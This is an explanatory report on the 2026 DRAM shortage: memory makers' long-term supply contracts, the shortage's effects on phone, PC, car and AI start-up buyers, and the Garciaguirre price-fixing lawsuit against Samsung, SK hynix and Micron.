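A long-term agreement (LTA) commits a buyer to a certain volume of memory for several years. Micron disclosed its first five-year agreement in March 2026 and had 16 by June.

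SK hynix had signed long-term supply agreements with 14 customers by late October, according to 권 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "14곳과 장기공급계약…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"*. The agreements usually run for five years, and some customers are already discussing extensions. The agreements cover more than half of the company's production capacity for 2027 and 2028. Prices follow the market within a range that depends on the customer and the product, and customers provide guarantees such as deposits. Nam described all 14 customers as cloud providers, but the company said only that they included cloud providers.

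Samsung has signed long-term agreements with ten large customers and is negotiating with ten more. It started with data center operators and is now also dealing with phone, car and network equipment companies. It aims to have 60% to 70% of its 2030 capacity under such agreements.

Micron has disclosed the most about the terms of its contracts, which it calls Strategic Customer Agreements. Most run from 2026 through 2030 on take-or-pay terms, so customers pay for the agreed volume whether or not they take it. Four of the customers are large cloud companies and nine are smaller suppliers to the car industry, according to Fortune (2026).

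Micron counts $100 billion as the minimum revenue it can legally enforce under the agreements, according to S&P Global (2026). Customers have backed this minimum with about $18 billion in cash deposits and $4 billion in letters of credit, which are promises from banks to pay if the customer doesn't. Micron can spend the cash as it likes, so a deposit works much like a loan from the customer.

In most of the agreements, Micron resets the price to the market every quarter within a floor and a ceiling, according to Futurum Group's *Micron Q3 FY 2026*. As a formula:

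contract price = the smaller of the ceiling and (the larger of the floor and the market price)

A few agreements, covering a modest share of the revenue, have fixed prices or no price limits. Once Micron has signed all the agreements it plans, about 40% of its revenue will come from contracts with fixed prices or with ceilings at or near the market prices of the second quarter of 2026, according to Platform Aeronaut's *MU 3Q26 transcript*. The average DRAM price rose about 20% in the next quarter. A customer with a ceiling at the second-quarter price would then have paid about a sixth less than a buyer paying the new average.

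TrendForce expected ordinary DRAM contract prices to rise more slowly in the fourth quarter, by 10–15%, and gave price ceilings like these, which cover nearly half of purchases, as one of two reasons, Evertiq reported. If that half has already reached its ceilings, prices for the other half must rise by roughly 20–30% to produce the same average. The average can therefore rise more slowly while buyers without ceilings face increases almost as steep as before.

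Deposits also help memory makers judge demand, which they couldn't do from the open-ended orders of late 2025. A customer that has to put down cash and pay for volume it doesn't use has much less reason to inflate its order. SK hynix said it included deposits so that customers' purchasing plans would turn into orders and shipments.

### Who loses if prices fall

The floor determines how the customer and the memory maker share the risk of lower prices. The example below sets the floor at 50 and the ceiling at 100, roughly the market price when the customer signed.

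| Market price | Contract price | Result for the customer |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 100 | Pays 30 less than the market price |
| 75 | 75 | Pays the market price |
| 30 | 50 | Pays 20 more than the market price |

Between the floor and ceiling prices, the memory maker bears all the price risk. If the market price falls from 100 to 75, its revenue from the contract falls by a quarter. If the market price drops below the floor, the customer bears the risk of any further fall. The customer also bears the volume risk at every price, because it has to pay for memory it may no longer need.

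Micron hasn't published its price floors, but it said they would give it a gross margin well above its best quarter in any past cycle. In June, it expected a gross margin of about 86% in the following quarter. If its prices halved and its costs stayed the same, the margin would still be 72%. Market prices could therefore fall a long way before the floors took effect, and Micron would lose much of its revenue but remain very profitable.

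According to TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026), the cloud companies' agreements with other makers also have price floors, which limit suppliers' risk if prices drop. But a floor only helps if the customer keeps buying. Micron's deposits and letters of credit cover about 22% of the minimum revenue. For the rest, Micron must rely on customers to honor their contracts in a downturn, or enforce the contracts in court.

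Companies without long agreements would gain the most from a glut. Suppose output exceeds demand by 5% and the elasticity of demand is 0.2. If every buyer responds to price, the price has to fall 22% for buyers to take the extra memory. If take-or-pay contracts fix half the market's purchases, the other half has to absorb a surplus equal to 10% of its demand, and the price falls 38%. Fixed volumes could make a fall in price steeper once it starts. In September, Counterpoint Research (2026) argued that the agreements made a gradual price decline unlikely for at least a year and a half.

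### Whether memory went to its best use

TechRadar reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI complained on a podcast in October 2026 about how much scarce DRAM is in people's computers and called the situation "quite terrible". After a backlash, Altman said people had taken his remarks out of context and that he wanted everyone to have plenty of RAM.

The remark has a reasonable economic argument behind it. A cloud server can work for many people around the clock, while a laptop's memory sits idle when its owner sleeps. If a laptop runs four hours a day and a server runs 20, a gigabyte in the server is in use for five times as long. High prices also encourage buyers to give up the memory they need least, which an outside authority could not easily identify.

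Hours of use are a poor measure of value, though. People buy a laptop partly to have it ready when they need it and to use their files and programs without an internet connection. Prices allocate memory by willingness to pay, which depends on how much money a buyer has as well as on how useful the memory would be. A student who can't afford a laptop at the new price may need the memory more than a cloud company needs one more server.

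Cloud companies' bids also reflect revenue they only hope to earn. Some of that revenue would come from taking customers away from competitors, which is worth much more to the company than to everyone else. The high bids and the cloud companies' signed contracts are evidence that many customers want AI services, and none of this proves that too much memory went to data centers. But the bids probably overstate how much better off people are when memory moves from laptops to servers.

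Long reservations are harder to defend as a way of getting memory to whoever values it most, because other buyers can't bid for the reserved chips. Team Group paid 30–50% more than the contract price for chips, while customers with price ceilings bought similar chips for less, and some of those customers may have had a less valuable use for them. The problem is clearer with HBM. Judged by price, makers were putting too many wafers into HBM once DDR5 earned more per wafer, but they had already sold the HBM output.

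The agreements have benefits that this comparison leaves out. A maker that knows it has sold half its output for 2028 can build a factory with less fear of another slump like the one in 2023. A customer with assured supply can commit to a data center or a new car model. If everyone had to buy memory at each day's price, both sides would probably invest less, and the shortage might last longer.

Deposits, however, favor companies that can raise money cheaply. Micron's cash deposits come to about $18 for every $100 of minimum purchases. If Micron holds a deposit for five years and returns it without interest, a company that borrows at 5% would pay about $5 in interest on the $18, and one that borrows at 15% would pay about $18. The second company would need to get much more value from the same memory to justify the same contract. The large cloud companies borrow at some of the lowest rates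 in the world, while many AI start-ups can hardly borrow at all.

Smaller companies can still get contracts, as nine car industry suppliers did with Micron. They could probably predict their needs better than most, because a car model stays in production for years and uses a known amount of memory. A start-up that doesn't know how much memory it will need in 2030 would take a large risk by signing a five-year take-or-pay contract, even if it could raise the deposit.

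## What the shortage did to device makers and smaller AI buyers in 2026

Phone and PC makers shipped about a fifth fewer devices in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Phone shipments fell 22.0% to 255.3 million, the steepest quarterly drop on record, according to *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026) from the market research firm IDC. PC shipments fell 20.1% to 62.7 million, according to IDC's *PC Market Woes Continue* (2026). Shipments include devices that shops and distributors haven't sold yet, so these figures don't measure how many devices people bought.

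### Forecasts for phones and PCs

In November 2025, IDC expected phone shipments to fall only 0.9% in 2026, according to Developing Telecoms' *IDC* (2026). A month later, IDC's *Global Memory Shortage Crisis* (2025) kept that forecast but added two worse scenarios. In February, IDC's *Worldwide Smartphone Market to Decline 13% in 2026* (Popal and Jeronimo, 2026) forecast a 12.9% drop, more than twice the decline in the pessimistic scenario.

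| Date of IDC forecast | Phone shipments in 2026 | PC shipments in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | −0.9% | −2.4% |
| December 2025, pessimistic scenario | −5.2% | −8.9% |
| February and March 2026 | −12.9% | −11.3% |
| May and June 2026 | −13.9% | −11.3% |
| August 2026 | −16.7% | – |
| December 2026 | −14.0% | −13.9% |

IDC's December forecast for 2026 phone shipments was about 35 million higher than its August one. Its forecast for 2027 was 953 million, 72 million lower than in August, as Gangwar (2026) reported in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*. The total for the two years therefore fell by almost 40 million. Phone makers may have moved some shipments forward into 2026. In October, IDC said that some had raised their production plans because they expected parts to be scarcer in 2027.

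For every 100 phones shipped in 2025, Counterpoint Research expects 81 in 2027 and 86 in 2028, according to GeekRadar's *Why a 6% smartphone rebound would still leave shipments below 2025* (2026). IDC's forecasts are lower, working out to 75 and 78. IDC also expects PC shipments to total 227 million in 2027, the fewest since 2005, according to TechSpot's *PC shipments are headed for their lowest level since 2005* (2026).

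IDC's phone forecast for 2026 fell by about 13 percentage points, or roughly 165 million phones, between November 2025 and December 2026. This drop is only a rough measure of the damage from the memory shortage. The November forecast already allowed for some shortage, so the full effect could be larger. But IDC's *Worldwide Smartphone Market to Decline 13.9% in 2026* (2026) attributes part of the decline to the war between the United States and Iran, which raised oil and transport costs.

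The third-quarter drop in PC shipments overstates the underlying decline. Manufacturers and shops had stocked up earlier in the year to get ahead of price rises, then ordered less while they sold that stock. Second-quarter shipments fell only 3.8%. Across both quarters, shipments were about 12% lower than a year earlier.

### The end of the cheapest phones

The shortage hurt cheap phones most, because memory was already a large part of their cost. By the second quarter of 2026, after nearly quadrupling in a year, memory costs made up more than 65% of the cost of parts in low-end phones, according to IDC's *Smartphone Market Insights* (2026).

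If the parts of a cheap phone now cost $100, including $65 for memory, the same memory would have cost about $16 a year earlier and all the parts about $51. The maker's parts cost has nearly doubled. In an expensive phone where memory was 12% of the cost of parts, the same fourfold increase in memory prices adds only 36% to the total, and the maker usually has a larger profit margin to absorb it.

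Manufacturers shipped 173 million phones priced below $100 in 2025. Shipments of these phones fell almost 60% in the second quarter of 2026, and IDC doesn't expect them to become profitable again even after the shortage ends. Some Chinese makers repackaged older models or went back to 4G to keep prices below $200.

IDC expects shipments of phones priced below $200 to fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027, according to GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026). That drop of about 353 million is larger than the 314 million drop IDC expects across the whole market, which implies that makers will ship about 5% more phones priced at $200 or above than in 2025. Some of these will be existing models whose prices have risen, for example from $180 to $220, so they leave the sub-$200 category but remain on sale.

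Average prices are misleading for the same reason. IDC expects the average phone price to rise from about $455 in 2025 to $682 in 2027. As GeekRadar pointed out, the average can rise even if no model changes price, because cheap phones make up a smaller share of sales. If phones below $200 averaged $130 in 2025, the others averaged about $690. With both prices unchanged, the smaller share of cheap phones would raise the overall average to about $585, accounting for more than half of the expected increase.

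Individual models are getting more expensive too, and IDC expects every major brand to raise prices by 10–30%. Buyers who already planned to spend $700 on a phone face a smaller increase than the average suggests, but those looking for a $90 phone may not find one.

The losses are therefore largest in poorer regions. In May IDC expected 2026 phone shipments to fall 23% in the Middle East and Africa and 19% in Central and Eastern Europe, but only 6.3% in North America, where 60% of the phones shipped early in the year cost more than $800.

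### Apple, Samsung and Huawei

Apple shipped 14.9% more phones in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and Samsung shipped 8.1% more. All other phone makers together shipped about 18% fewer. IDC attributed the difference to early supply deals and to expensive models, in which memory is a smaller share of the cost. Apple's cash and long-term agreements let it secure memory 12 to 24 months ahead. Some customers also bought iPhones early because they feared price rises.

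Contracts protected Apple only temporarily. CSIS reported that Apple raised the prices of new products in June, and that its chief executive, Tim Cook, called the situation "unsustainable" after the company had tried to shield its customers. Apple's own explanation doesn't show how much of the increase covered memory costs.

Samsung's phone division has a more dependable memory supply than most rivals because it belongs to the world's largest memory maker. However, Samsung can't sell the chips it puts in its phones to cloud companies at the market price. If the phone division pays that price, its own profit falls, but the money stays within Samsung.

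Huawei's shipments grew 19.9% in the same quarter. IDC credited steady prices in China, promotions and loyal customers. Memory supply may also have helped, because Huawei buys from the Chinese maker CXMT and so depends less on the three large suppliers than Apple or Xiaomi does.

### PC makers and people who build their own

HP spent much more on the parts for each PC. Early in 2026 its chief financial officer, Karen Parkhill, said that memory and storage had grown from 15–18% of the cost of parts to an estimated 35% for the fiscal year, according to PC Gamer's *HP warns that memory now makes up around 35% of the cost*. If the other parts cost the same, the total rose by 26–31%. In November, Ehsan (2026) put memory's share at 40% in *HP Earnings*, which would mean an increase of 37–42% on the same assumption.

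HP signed long-term agreements to cover its memory needs for the fiscal year and approved new suppliers, Supply Chain Dive reported, but its costs still rose. In the three months to October, HP's PC division shipped 29% fewer units, but its revenue rose 14% to $11.8 billion, according to Xinhua's *HP quarterly revenue rises 9.3 pct, profit falls* (2026). Revenue per unit therefore rose about 60%, partly because businesses made up a larger share of its sales.

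Even so, the division's operating margin fell from 5.8% to 3.0%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *HP (HPQ) Q4 2026* (2026). That is about $350 million of profit, down from $600 million a year earlier. HP's shipments also fell more than the PC market's, although IDC had expected the largest makers to gain share because they had more inventory and bargaining power.

Dell also expected to raise PC prices by 15–20%, and Lenovo announced increases. IDC forecast that the average PC price would rise 18.3% in 2026.

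Cheap laptops have the same problem as cheap phones. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of DDR5 needs eight 16-gigabit chips. At the contract prices Herbst reported, those chips cost about $70 in October 2025 and $384 in September 2026. A maker can't keep selling a laptop for $500 when its memory costs $314 more. Gartner predicted that PCs below $500 would disappear by 2028.

People who build or upgrade their own PCs also lost a familiar supplier. In December 2025 Micron announced that, to free up memory for larger customers, it would close Crucial, its consumer brand of memory and storage drives, and stop shipping to shops in February 2026. The closure didn't reduce the world's memory output, but it left these buyers with fewer sellers, and the remaining module makers were short of chips themselves.

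### Customers who kept buying

Best Buy, the American electronics chain, said that people were still buying laptops and other electronics they needed despite the higher prices, according to CSIS. Some retailers' experience could differ from the worldwide figures because North America was one of the least affected regions and many people bought early to avoid later price increases.

Shops can also take in more money while selling fewer devices. *PC Market Runs Low on RAM to Grow* (Ubrani and Bouchard, 2026) noted that PC revenue was rising even as shipments fell. IDC expects spending on phones to rise from about $577 billion in 2025 to $650 billion in 2027, while the number of phones sold falls by a quarter.

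Some customers even moved to more expensive machines. HP said that shipments of AI PCs, which have a built-in processor for running AI models, exceeded its expectations because customers wanted to run AI on their own computers (Alspach, 2026, *HP’s AI PC, Memory, New CEO Updates*). These machines tend to need more memory than ordinary PCs, so their buyers added to the demand for memory.

By October, both the memory shortage and weak demand were holding back PC sales. Shops and distributors worried that they had too many PCs, as high prices were putting buyers off. IDC thought this could lead to promotions, though not to a return to 2025 prices. In December it pointed to holiday offers of 16-gigabyte laptops for under $500. Some of these laptops were probably built with cheaper memory earlier in the year, in which case the offers will end when the stock runs out.

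### Cars, network equipment and medical devices

Phone makers release new models every year and can switch memory suppliers or fit less memory each time. Carmakers are tied to their existing suppliers, CSIS noted, because a car's electronics stay much the same for years and they need a long time to approve replacement parts.

Approval takes a long time because most of the tests have to happen in sequence. The chipmaker first tests samples of the memory, usually to the car industry's AEC-Q100 standard, which includes running chips for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, at the highest temperature in their rated range. The company that makes the car's electronic control unit then checks that its processor works reliably with the new memory at every temperature and voltage it may meet. Finally, the carmaker tests the finished unit and approves the change. If the unit fails, engineers have to fix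 the problem and repeat some of the earlier tests.

Moving to a newer type of memory takes even longer. A DDR5 chip can't replace a DDR4 chip on the same circuit board because the two have different connections and run at different voltages. The device maker needs a new board and often a new processor, and then has to test both. This left car and industrial customers exposed when the large memory makers began phasing out DDR4.

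Medical device makers also have to document that a new part leaves the device safe. In the United States, they may need new clearance from the Food and Drug Administration if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Makers of network equipment have to test that a new part can withstand years of continuous use, often outdoors.

Even a buyer that completes these tests may gain little. All three large memory makers are short of capacity, so a second supplier may have nothing to sell by the time its part passes.

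Judging by Micron's results, car and industrial customers kept their supply by paying about 3.5 times as much for it. That makes sense for a carmaker. If a $40,000 car contains $100 of memory, paying 3.5 times as much adds $250, or about 0.6% of the car's price, while a missing chip can stop the carmaker from selling the car.

The Swedish company Ericsson reported higher costs for its base stations, the radio equipment in mobile networks, but didn't say how much of the increase came from memory. Industry associations, which were asking the US government for help, also warned of disruption to car and medical device production. Their warnings don't establish how many factories had to stop.

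### How a cloud company's order raises a start-up's costs

Most AI start-ups rent accelerators from cloud companies or pay to use another company's model rather than buying memory themselves. A large cloud company's memory order can still raise start-ups' costs by increasing the price of servers and then accelerator rents.

When a large cloud company reserves server memory, server makers such as Dell have to compete for what is left. They pass the higher cost on to smaller cloud companies, universities and others that buy their machines. A smaller cloud company then has to recover that cost from its customers:

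memory cost per rented hour = price of the memory ÷ (hours in service × share of those hours rented)

If a company keeps an accelerator for five years and rents it out 70% of the time, it has 30,660 hours to recover the cost. The table applies the formula to a server with 750 gigabytes of ordinary DRAM per accelerator, as in Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack.

| Buyer | DRAM price per gigabit | Ordinary DRAM per accelerator | Cost per rented hour |
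|---|---|---|---|
| Any buyer, third quarter of 2025 | About $0.50 | $3,000 | $0.10 |
| Large cloud company with a price ceiling, third quarter of 2026 | $1.58 | $9,500 | $0.31 |
| Buyer at the average price, third quarter of 2026 | $1.90 | $11,400 | $0.37 |
| Buyer paying 30–50% above the average, third quarter of 2026 | $2.47–2.85 | $14,800–17,100 | $0.48–0.56 |

The 2025 price comes from Counterpoint's revenue growth and an assumed rise in shipments. The ceiling is the second-quarter 2026 average, and the premium in the last row is what Team Group paid on the spot market. The calculation leaves out interest, storage and HBM. Server memory may also cost more than average DRAM.

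In this example, the smaller company has to charge 17 to 25 cents an hour more than the large one to cover the same memory. If accelerators rent for $4 an hour, that is 4–6% of the rent. The smaller company's memory cost has also risen by 38 to 46 cents an hour in a year, about a tenth of the rent. Memory alone would therefore raise rents noticeably, but by far less than the fourfold rise in DRAM prices.

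Rents can rise by more than costs when new accelerators arrive late, because customers compete for existing ones. An H100 from 2023 can become more expensive to rent even though its owner bought the memory cheaply, and the owner keeps the difference. Higher rents therefore help small cloud companies that already own many accelerators and hurt those trying to expand.

Long-term reservations concentrate the shortage on customers who don't have them. Suppose large customers have reserved 80% of a cloud company's accelerators and then reserve another 5% of the total. The share left for everyone else drops from 20% to 15%, a cut of a quarter. Some of those customers will have to wait or pay more, even though the company has the same number of accelerators.

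New customers are also more exposed to price rises than existing ones, because cloud companies such as Microsoft can build higher hardware costs into newer contracts. A start-up that signs its first contract in late 2026 may pay more than a competitor that signed two years earlier. Both may be unable to get some hardware. According to TechSpot, the large cloud companies have sometimes secured chips before they had the power or buildings to use them.

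CSIS expects smaller companies, universities and governments to face higher prices and have less access to computing power. The prediction fits how the market works, but CSIS gives no rental prices, waiting times or count of projects that couldn't get accelerators to support it. The falls in phone and PC shipments are much better documented than any loss of access for small AI buyers.

Universities and public computing programs usually have fixed budgets, so if servers cost 25% more, they can buy 20% fewer. Public purchases can also take months of bidding and approval, while some memory sellers in 2025 held their prices for only a day. A server maker that has to quote a price months ahead would probably charge more to cover the risk or decline to bid. Programs that already own their machines avoid these problems until they need to replace them or add more.

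A higher hourly rent for an accelerator doesn't always make AI more expensive to run. Eight HBM4 stacks have a maximum memory bandwidth 63% higher than eight HBM3E stacks. When bandwidth limits the speed of text generation, an accelerator with HBM4 could rent for up to 63% more without raising the cost per token. This helps a start-up only if it can get the newer accelerators and has enough users to keep them busy.

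## The dispute over whether suppliers held back output, June to December 2026

On June 25, 2026, 17 buyers sued Samsung, SK hynix and Micron in a federal court in California. They allege that the three companies agreed to limit the supply of ordinary DRAM and used the move to HBM as cover, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung, SK hynix, and Micron sued over alleged DRAM price fixing*. If the buyers are right, cloud demand explains less of the price rise than it seems to.

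The plaintiffs in Garciaguirre v. Samsung Electronics are 14 individuals and three small computer businesses that bought their memory from shops and device makers rather than from the three companies. They want to represent everyone in the same position, and they seek treble damages (three times the overcharge) and a court order barring the alleged coordination. Federal antitrust law generally lets only direct customers collect damages, so the plaintiffs combined a federal claim with claims under the laws of five states. Both sides agree that the state claims succeed or fail with the federal one.

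### What the buyers allege

The buyers describe a series of similar moves by three companies that together had more than 91% of the world's DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2025. They say the companies cut production from late 2022, then shifted capacity to HBM and signed long-term contracts that kept it there. Samsung and SK hynix allegedly refused to sign such contracts with large customers for ordinary DRAM. Between April and June 2025, all three companies announced that they would wind down DDR4.

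Samsung and Micron also allegedly delayed or halted new DRAM factories, and in December 2025 Micron said it would close its consumer brand, Crucial. The buyers say that a month later all three companies began vetting customers with nearly identical questions. LitNews' *Judge Refuses to Dismiss DRAM Supply Conspiracy Suit* (2026) gives the fullest account of these allegations.

The buyers allege that prices rose 697%, to about eight times their earlier level. LitNews gives the period as 18 months, while Tom's Hardware gives it as four years. The buyers argue that competing companies would have responded by making more ordinary DRAM. They call the failure to do so "contrary to all economic and business logic", as quoted in MLex's *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron accused in US of fixing DRAM prices* (2026).

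### Agreement and parallel conduct

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. It doesn't prohibit a company from deciding on its own to make fewer chips, even if it expects its rivals to do the same. Suppose SK hynix tells investors it is cutting production. Micron can see that cutting its own production would now raise prices instead of losing it customers to SK hynix, so it cuts too. Lawyers call this conscious parallelism, and it is legal because the companies never agreed to anything.

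Companies with large market shares can gain from holding back even without expecting rivals to follow. If a maker produces 1% more chips, world output rises by 1% times the maker's market share, and the price falls by that amount divided by the elasticity of demand:

change in the maker's revenue ≈ 1% − 1% × (market share ÷ elasticity)

The maker's revenue therefore rises only if its market share is smaller than the elasticity. The table applies this condition to makers' shares of DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

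| Maker | Market share | Change in revenue from 1% more output, elasticity 0.2 | Change in revenue from 1% more output, elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 37.8% | −0.9% | +0.2% |
| SK hynix | 28.7% | −0.4% | +0.4% |
| Micron | 20.6% | About 0 | +0.6% |
| CXMT | 9% | +0.5% | +0.8% |
| The big three acting as one | 87.1% | −3.3% | −0.7% |

At a demand elasticity of 0.2, none of the big three would gain revenue by producing more, and each would also have to pay to make the extra chips. It can therefore make sense for a large seller acting alone to expand slowly even when prices are at record highs.

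At a demand elasticity of 0.5, each company gains by expanding alone, but the three together gain by holding back, so an agreement would affect how much they produce. The elasticity is probably closer to 0.5 over several years than over one quarter, because buyers then have time to redesign products or give up on them. Decisions about factories, which run for many years, should therefore be better evidence of whether there was an agreement than decisions about next quarter's output. But caution is also a more plausible reason for holding back on factories, since all three companies had just been through the slump of 2023.

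Prices and output alone can't show whether suppliers agreed to hold back production, because they can look much the same with or without an agreement. Courts therefore look for "plus factors", additional facts that suggest the companies had agreed beforehand. A common one is behavior that would hurt a company unless its rivals did the same. In an earlier case about musical instruments, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, required the behavior to be so risky without an agreement that "no reasonable firm" would engage in it.

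### The cartel of 1999–2002 and the suits that failed

Two of the three companies have broken antitrust law before. Samsung pleaded guilty to fixing DRAM prices between April 1999 and June 2002 and paid a $300 million fine, then the second-largest for a criminal antitrust case in American history. Hynix, now SK hynix, was fined $185 million, and the German company Infineon was fined $160 million. Four Infineon executives went to prison for four to six months, according to the Department of Justice's *Samsung Agrees to Plead Guilty and to Pay $300 Million Criminal Fine* (2005). The department later charged a Japanese manufacturer as well.

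Prosecutors in that case had direct evidence of an agreement. Competitors met and discussed what to charge particular customers, including Dell, Apple and IBM. They agreed on price levels and quoted prices to match. They also exchanged sales figures to check that the others were keeping to the deal. Buyers who sued over the same conduct settled for $345 million in 2006, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron Accused of Fixing DRAM Prices*.

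Micron avoided a penalty by cooperating with the investigation (TrendForce, *Samsung, SK hynix, Micron Face U.S. Class-Action Lawsuit*, 2026). One of its regional sales managers, Alfred Censullo, pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice for withholding and altering documents that a grand jury had ordered Micron to hand over in June 2002.

Later plaintiffs had no such evidence. In 2018 the law firm Hagens Berman sued the same three companies on behalf of indirect purchasers, alleging that they had restricted supply from 2016 to 2018. Judge Jeffrey White dismissed the case in September 2019, and the plaintiffs amended their complaint the next month, according to Simpson Thacher (2022), the law firm that represented Micron. The court dismissed the case again in 2020.

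The plaintiffs appealed, listing eight "plus factors". In March 2022 a unanimous Ninth Circuit panel considered each one, according to *Making History*, an account by Samsung's lawyers at O'Melveny. The judges found that "lawful, unchoreographed free-market behavior" was the more likely explanation, according to Tom's Hardware. By the time of the new lawsuit, federal courts had twice declined to infer an agreement from parallel production cuts (James, 2026, *Inside the history of DRAM price-fixing lawsuits*).

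These rulings put plaintiffs in a difficult position because companies that fix prices normally do so in private, and customers rarely have proof when they sue. The best proof is in the companies' own files, which plaintiffs can usually demand only after a judge lets the case proceed. The indirect purchasers in the 2018 case never reached that stage.

### The memory makers' answer

The three companies asked the court to dismiss the new case, calling it a "repackaged version" of the one they had already won, according to Law360's *Samsung, Other Chipmakers Want Price-Fixing Suit Tossed*. They have said publicly that they act independently.

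The suppliers mainly argue that the AI boom gives each of them an obvious reason to favor data centers. The buyers acknowledge that HBM was the more profitable product when the suppliers began moving capacity to it. A company that wanted to earn more would have moved wafers to HBM whatever its rivals did, and all three faced the same customers and prices.

The companies also argue that their actions were not closely matched. Samsung announced its production cut months after the other two, and the companies say they left DDR4 on different timelines. They attribute the retreat partly to growing Chinese production.

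Physical limits on capacity also help the three companies' case, since full factories can't quickly increase output. TrendForce reported that all three say they are adding factories and production lines. The buyers reply that the companies could have started building earlier, so a lack of capacity in 2026 doesn't rebut the claim about what the companies agreed in 2023 or 2024.

### Judge Wise lets the case proceed

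On November 14, 2026, US District Judge Noël Wise refused to dismiss the lawsuit. She had to assume that the buyers' allegations were true and decide whether they plausibly suggested an agreement, not whether one existed. She compared the companies to "hawks flying in formation", according to Tom's Hardware's *Judge denies motion to dismiss DRAM price-fixing lawsuit*.

| Allegation | Judge Wise's view |
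|---|---|
| Production cuts from late 2022 | Parallel conduct, despite Samsung's later start |
| Move to HBM | Parallel conduct, but not enough by itself |
| Long contracts for HBM, reportedly refused for ordinary DRAM | Supports an agreement |
| Closing Crucial and delaying factories | Supports an agreement |
| Leaving DDR4 | Supports an agreement |
| Nearly identical questions to customers | Strongly supports an agreement |
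| Leaving DDR3, an older type | Set aside, because Micron kept making it |
| Statements to investors | No stronger than in the 2018 case |
| Meetings at industry conferences | Given no weight |
| A market with three main sellers | Neutral |

Source: LitNews.

The shift to HBM was the buyers' most prominent new argument, but it helped them less than press coverage in June had suggested. Judge Wise agreed with the companies that moving to a more profitable product doesn't imply a conspiracy. She gave more weight to their tying up capacity in long HBM contracts and failing to expand ordinary DRAM at record prices. At this stage, she wrote, these appeared to be moves that no reasonable firm would make without a prior agreement. She treated decisions about whether to build factories in the same way, citing a 1990 case about oil companies in which the Ninth Circuit noted that changes in refinery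 capacity are hard to reverse.

Some of these moves look less suspicious given facts that she couldn't weigh at this stage. HBM makers need committed buyers for stacks made for one accelerator, whereas a seller of ordinary DRAM that expects prices to rise does better by waiting to sign long-term agreements. Samsung has since signed such agreements, so any refusal was temporary. Closing Crucial didn't reduce Micron's output.

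If Micron's forecast is right, output of ordinary DRAM grew about 19% in 2026, which also seems inconsistent with the buyers' claim that the companies kept cutting it. The buyers could still argue that output would have grown faster with real competition.

The buyers' case on DDR4 is stronger in their complaint than in the public record. Judge Wise noted that, according to the buyers, all three companies decided to exit DDR4 in the same quarter, while customers still used it widely. She found that the companies had offered no reason for such a sudden exit apart from Chinese competition, which was not in the complaint. But Samsung had told customers a year before that quarter that it was ending one type of DDR4. CXMT, which the buyers don't accuse, also gave up most of its DDR4 production, which suggests that there were ordinary commercial reasons to do so.

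The questions the companies put to their customers are harder to explain without coordination. The companies argued that booming demand for AI explained the questions, but Judge Wise pointed out that the vetting began in January 2026, years after the boom had started. The buyers also didn't have to allege that the companies had exchanged information about the vetting. Every memory maker had a reason to check its customers that winter, because some buyers had placed open-ended orders and others were hoarding. That explains why all three might have started asking questions at about the same time, but it explains less well why the questions were nearly identical, unless the companies copied them from customers who had received a rival's list.

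The court had made no further ruling by early December. The companies have until December 7 to file their answers, and the first case management conference is on January 12, 2027. If the case continues, the buyers can ask for internal documents and question employees under oath. Messages about how each company wrote its customer questions would be far more informative than anything now public. To reach a trial, the buyers will need evidence that tends to rule out independent decisions, which is harder than showing that their claims are plausible.

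### How much an agreement could explain

An agreement among suppliers could have raised prices considerably without being the main cause of the shortage. If the price elasticity of demand is 0.2, holding output 5% below its competitive level raises prices 29%. For restriction alone to have caused the 3.4-fold rise in the average DRAM price in 2026, suppliers would have had to hold output 22% below that level, or 12% below it if the elasticity is 0.1.

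Without an agreement, output would have had to grow by about 36% to 53% in 2026, compared with the 20% Micron expected. Makers could not have added that much in one year. A restriction that began in late 2022 would have had longer to build up, so a gap of 12% is conceivable, but that explanation assumes no growth in cloud demand, which clearly outpaced supply. The losses of 2023 also gave each company its own reason to cut investment.

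If the buyers won, prices would not necessarily fall quickly either. A court could order the companies to stop coordinating and pay damages, but new factories would still take years to build, and each company could lawfully go on limiting its own output.

### Requests to the US government

Device makers have asked the US government for faster help. Nine industry associations wrote to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about an "urgent imbalance" in the memory market, CSIS reported. They wanted the government to

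- expand memory production in the United States and allied countries;
- negotiate trade deals that make supply chains more resilient;
- make sure that existing output reaches companies that sell to consumers;
- look for ways to use the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes American chip factories, to relieve the shortage;
- remove regulations that limit global supply.

Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio, a state with a large car industry, also wrote to Lutnick. He stressed the risk to carmakers and the country's reliance on a single American memory maker. He wanted the administration to put domestic demand first in its dealings with Micron, SK hynix and Samsung.

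Of these requests, redirecting existing output would work fastest, but it would only move the shortage, because every chip that officials sent to a laptop maker would be taken from a server or another product. U.S. officials would also have few American-made chips to redirect. Micron produces less than 2% of its memory in the United States and has about a fifth of the world's DRAM revenue, so its American output is probably less than half a percent of the world total. Federal subsidies are supposed to raise the share it makes domestically to 10% over the next decade.

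The government has more influence through its funding. It has awarded Micron more than $6 billion under the CHIPS Act, and SK hynix stands to receive more than $450 million. Officials could in principle ask for something in return, such as a supply of memory reserved for carmakers. Memory makers could also partner with other chipmakers and convert their factories, which could add supply.

All three memory makers oppose intervention, saying that government action on prices or capacity could "distort" the market and make the shortage worse. This is a good argument, because if officials capped prices, buyers would want more of the same limited output and the makers would have less reason to build factories. The companies also have a financial interest in making it, since they were earning record margins.

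The argument is weaker against reserving a modest volume for car or medical device makers. This would work much like the long-term agreements suppliers have already signed, but officials would have to decide which products are essential when every industry would claim that its own are.

### Apple and Chinese memory

Apple argues that makers of nonsensitive consumer electronics could get quick relief from the shortage if Washington let them buy Chinese memory. The main suppliers would be CXMT and, for flash, YMTC. Lawmakers have indicated that other American technology companies, which they didn't name, are also looking into buying Chinese memory.

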